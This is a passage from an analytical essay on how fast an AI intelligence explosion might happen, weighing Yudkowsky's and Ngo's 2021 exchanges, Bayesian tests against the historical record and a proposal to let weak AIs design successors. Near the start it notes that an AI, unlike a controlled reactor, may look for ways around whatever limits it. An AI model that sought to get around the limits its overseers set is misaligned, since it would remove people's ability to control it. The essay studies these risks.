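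With k at 1.0006, the reaction in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further decay of split atoms. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. The heights of the plateaus depend only on k, so they would have been the same in both cases. Readings from below the threshold can therefore show that an explosion is close but reveal little about its speed.

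For AI, the closest equivalent to such a reading is Cunningham and colleagues' attempt to calculate whether AI's help with research already sustains its own acceleration, but their calculation is much less reliable than a neutron counter. Yudkowsky also notes that an AI, unlike uranium bricks controlled by a cadmium rod, may look for ways around whatever limits it.

### Ngo asks for predictions

A takeoff theory that implies little about past data could still gain support by predicting new data. In a 2021 conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that none especially came to mind, and that on his model he isn't supposed to know such things without "a rare flash of predictability". But he accepted that successful predictions should count in a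 theory's favour, since he credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of what GPT-3 could do, and counted this as some evidence for Amodei's view of AI.

Ngo had pressed the point harder in an earlier conversation about expected utility theory, in which agents choose by weighing how much they want each outcome against how likely it is. That exchange was not about takeoff speed itself, but Yudkowsky relies on the theory when he argues that powerful AI will pursue goals effectively. When Ngo asked for successful predictions, Yudkowsky replied that the theory mostly predicts things people already know, such as that they want some things more than others. He compared this with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which is still a prediction even though it impresses nobody because everybody already knew it.

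In the transcript, Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to do when evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky said that we have only two major examples of general processes that design things, natural selection and humans, so we have to reason from facts we already know. Ngo thought this made the lack of predictions more worrying, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they have. He sees falsifiable predictions as almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said he would love to have a theory with a record of detailed predictions, but he doesn't have one. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who follows a guess about which way is north, with less confidence than if he had a map.

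This is a reasonable way to act, and the remaining disagreement is over how much less confident he should be. His own history suggests he should be much less confident. He told Ngo that in 2008 he had focused on self-improvement as the best answer to Hanson, and had missed that AI might advance rapidly just because developers used far more computing power. In his view, his argument about self-improvement was not false, but other things were also true and happened first.

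Ngo replied that the argument had an unstated premise, that nothing else would make it much less relevant. If that premise is false, the argument can be correct about its own subject but is wrong as an argument about the future. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises aloud. The exemption argument relies on the same premise. Self-improvement may be absent from the historical record, but a forecast also has to cover what the world will be like when self-improvement begins, which depends on processes already under way.

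When Ngo pushed for specifics, Yudkowsky made a testable guess that AI trained by current methods, without some deeper general intelligence, would remain worse at science than the least capable people. Ngo called this a strong prediction. Five years later, OpenAI's agents were completing many research tasks that take a person hours. If those agents lack general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense, those methods have probably gone further than he guessed. If they have it, an AI can have general intelligence for months without a sudden explosion.

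He can still disagree to some extent, because completing set tasks isn't the same as making discoveries. In 2021 he said that rearranging published arguments into plausible papers was not science, and that their passing peer review would not impress him. Ngo thought this was reasonable, but noted that it made it harder to find tests where the two would predict opposite results.

### Three demands and what they do to belief

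Part of the disagreement comes from combining three demands. A theory should not contradict existing observations. It is better if people can also derive those observations from it, and better still if it predicts new ones.

Yudkowsky accepts that a theory must not contradict the historical record, and he uses this rule against his opponents, as in his argument about difficulty curves for chips. But he declines to derive past growth rates.

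Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much this weakens his case. Suppose someone gives the fast theory a 30% chance and the gradual theory a 70% chance, and then considers how probable the historical record would be if each theory were true.

| Probability of the record if the fast theory is true | Probability of the record if the gradual theory is true | Belief in the fast theory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
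| 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 56% |

For the second row, the products are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the fast theory and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the gradual one. They add up to 0.72, and 0.09 is 12.5% of that.

In the first row, the claim to exemption succeeds. The fast theory doesn't cover history before AI, so its supporters can explain past growth the same way as everyone else. The record is then equally probable under both theories, and the probability of the fast theory stays at 30%. The exemption keeps that probability from falling to 12.5%, but it also keeps it from rising to 56%. The 30% must therefore rest on something other than the historical record.

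Supporters of a takeoff theory cannot exempt it from past data only when the data look unfavourable. Yudkowsky uses hominid brains as evidence that returns to better minds do not fall steeply. If steady brain growth raises the probability of his theory, slowing growth would have lowered it. He accepts this, since he sets out in his paper to show which curves history rules out. But critics can then ask whether each other record that bears on the returns to thinking, including the falling productivity of research, raises or lowers the theory's probability.

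The arithmetic is the same whether or not people knew the data before they proposed the theory. In principle, an old fact that a theory really implies supports it as much as a new one would. Yudkowsky told Ngo that some theories predict the past better than others when people derive the predictions correctly. Ngo answered that the dispute was over whether people had derived them correctly.

He worries because a theorist can adjust a theory until it fits past data. Suppose a correct theory is certain to fit a record and a wrong one has a 10% chance of fitting by luck. A fit on the first attempt then favours the correct theory by a factor of 10. If the theorist can try ten independent variations of a wrong theory, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the factor drops to about 1.5. Predictions avoid this problem because nobody can adjust a theory to data that do not exist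 yet. The same discount applies to Hanson's growth modes, which have many adjustable parameters.

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper allows new data to count against sudden takeoff. Developers occasionally build a system that is more intelligent than any earlier program that searched as many possibilities, or that searches more possibilities than any earlier program of equal intelligence. He thinks any such system could in principle set off an intelligence explosion, but none had when he wrote. He therefore applies Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next system a 1/(n + 2) probability of setting one off after n failures. After 20 failures, that is about 4.5% for the next system, and 49% for at least one of the next 20. The estimate falls slowly as failures accumulate, so someone who accepts the theory can stay worried for a long time.

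He was also uneasy about the argument that a superintelligence might do things nobody has thought of, because no evidence could defeat it. He wrote that such an argument is insensitive to reality, since it would sound equally convincing if it were false. He put it at the end of his case so that the rest would stand without it, and predicted that critics would ignore this.

### Growth curves that history could rule out

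Yudkowsky wanted each side to replace its informal argument with explicit growth curves that history could rule out. Each curve would show how much output comes from a given investment, such as how much chess programs improve with more computing power and engineering work. Each side would also say how its curves constrain each other, as Yudkowsky does when he puts the engineers' curve below evolution's.

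He divided the work into three stages. Researchers would first do this for one person's position at a time, to see whether any set of curves made the argument work. They would then put the positions into a common format, with a table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes and which observations are hard to reconcile with them. In the final and most ambitious stage, they would combine everything in one model, give more weight to simpler curves, update on history and calculate the probability of an intelligence explosion.

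He wanted researchers to keep every curve consistent with history, rather than only the one that fits best, because nobody knows exactly how hard it was to evolve a human from *Homo erectus*. The uncertainty in the forecast should then reflect the range of those curves. He also suggested deleting parts of the finished model and checking whether the rest could predict them. This would partly meet Hanson's demand, since it tests the model's concepts on cases where we know the answer.

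Checking theories against past data can make some of them much less likely, but the main difficulty is that several theories may fit the data equally well. Suppose a self-improving AI could follow one of three curves, which we consider equally likely at first. On the first, returns fall so steeply that improvement fizzles out. On the second, ability grows at a steady percentage rate, and on the third it accelerates. If the historical record has a probability of 0.05 on the first curve and 0.6 on each of the others, the probabilities of the three curves become 4%, 48% and 48%.

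In this example, the historical record nearly rules out the fizzle but doesn't help distinguish steady growth from an explosion. Yudkowsky expected history to narrow the options further. He endorsed a fast takeoff because he thought history ruled out most regular curves that would prevent one. But on his own cautious reading, the hominid record requires only the middle curve, and the record of research in the wider economy is compatible with returns too low for an explosion.

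He thought the whole project might be the size of a doctoral thesis, or might need several researchers and serious funding. He hoped it would answer a few yes-or-no questions rather than predict dates. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model had predicted no explosion, he would probably have expected to find a mistake in it. MIRI was willing to sponsor the work if the researchers seemed free of strong biases, including a bias towards neutral or uncertain conclusions.

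Nobody appears to have put evolution, chess, chips and the economy into one model that both sides accept as a fair statement of their views. Roodman's probabilistic model came closest for economic growth, and other economists have estimated the returns to research on chips and AI software. Each of these efforts covers one or two of the records on Yudkowsky's list.

One later suggestion was to measure the returns directly. Researchers would give weak AIs a description of their own design, let them propose successors, train the best candidates and repeat this for many generations. This would show whether improvement became easier or harder with each generation, using data on AIs designing their successors, which the historical record lacks. The researchers would have to stop before the systems became dangerous, so they would still need to extrapolate over the range of capability that matters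 most.
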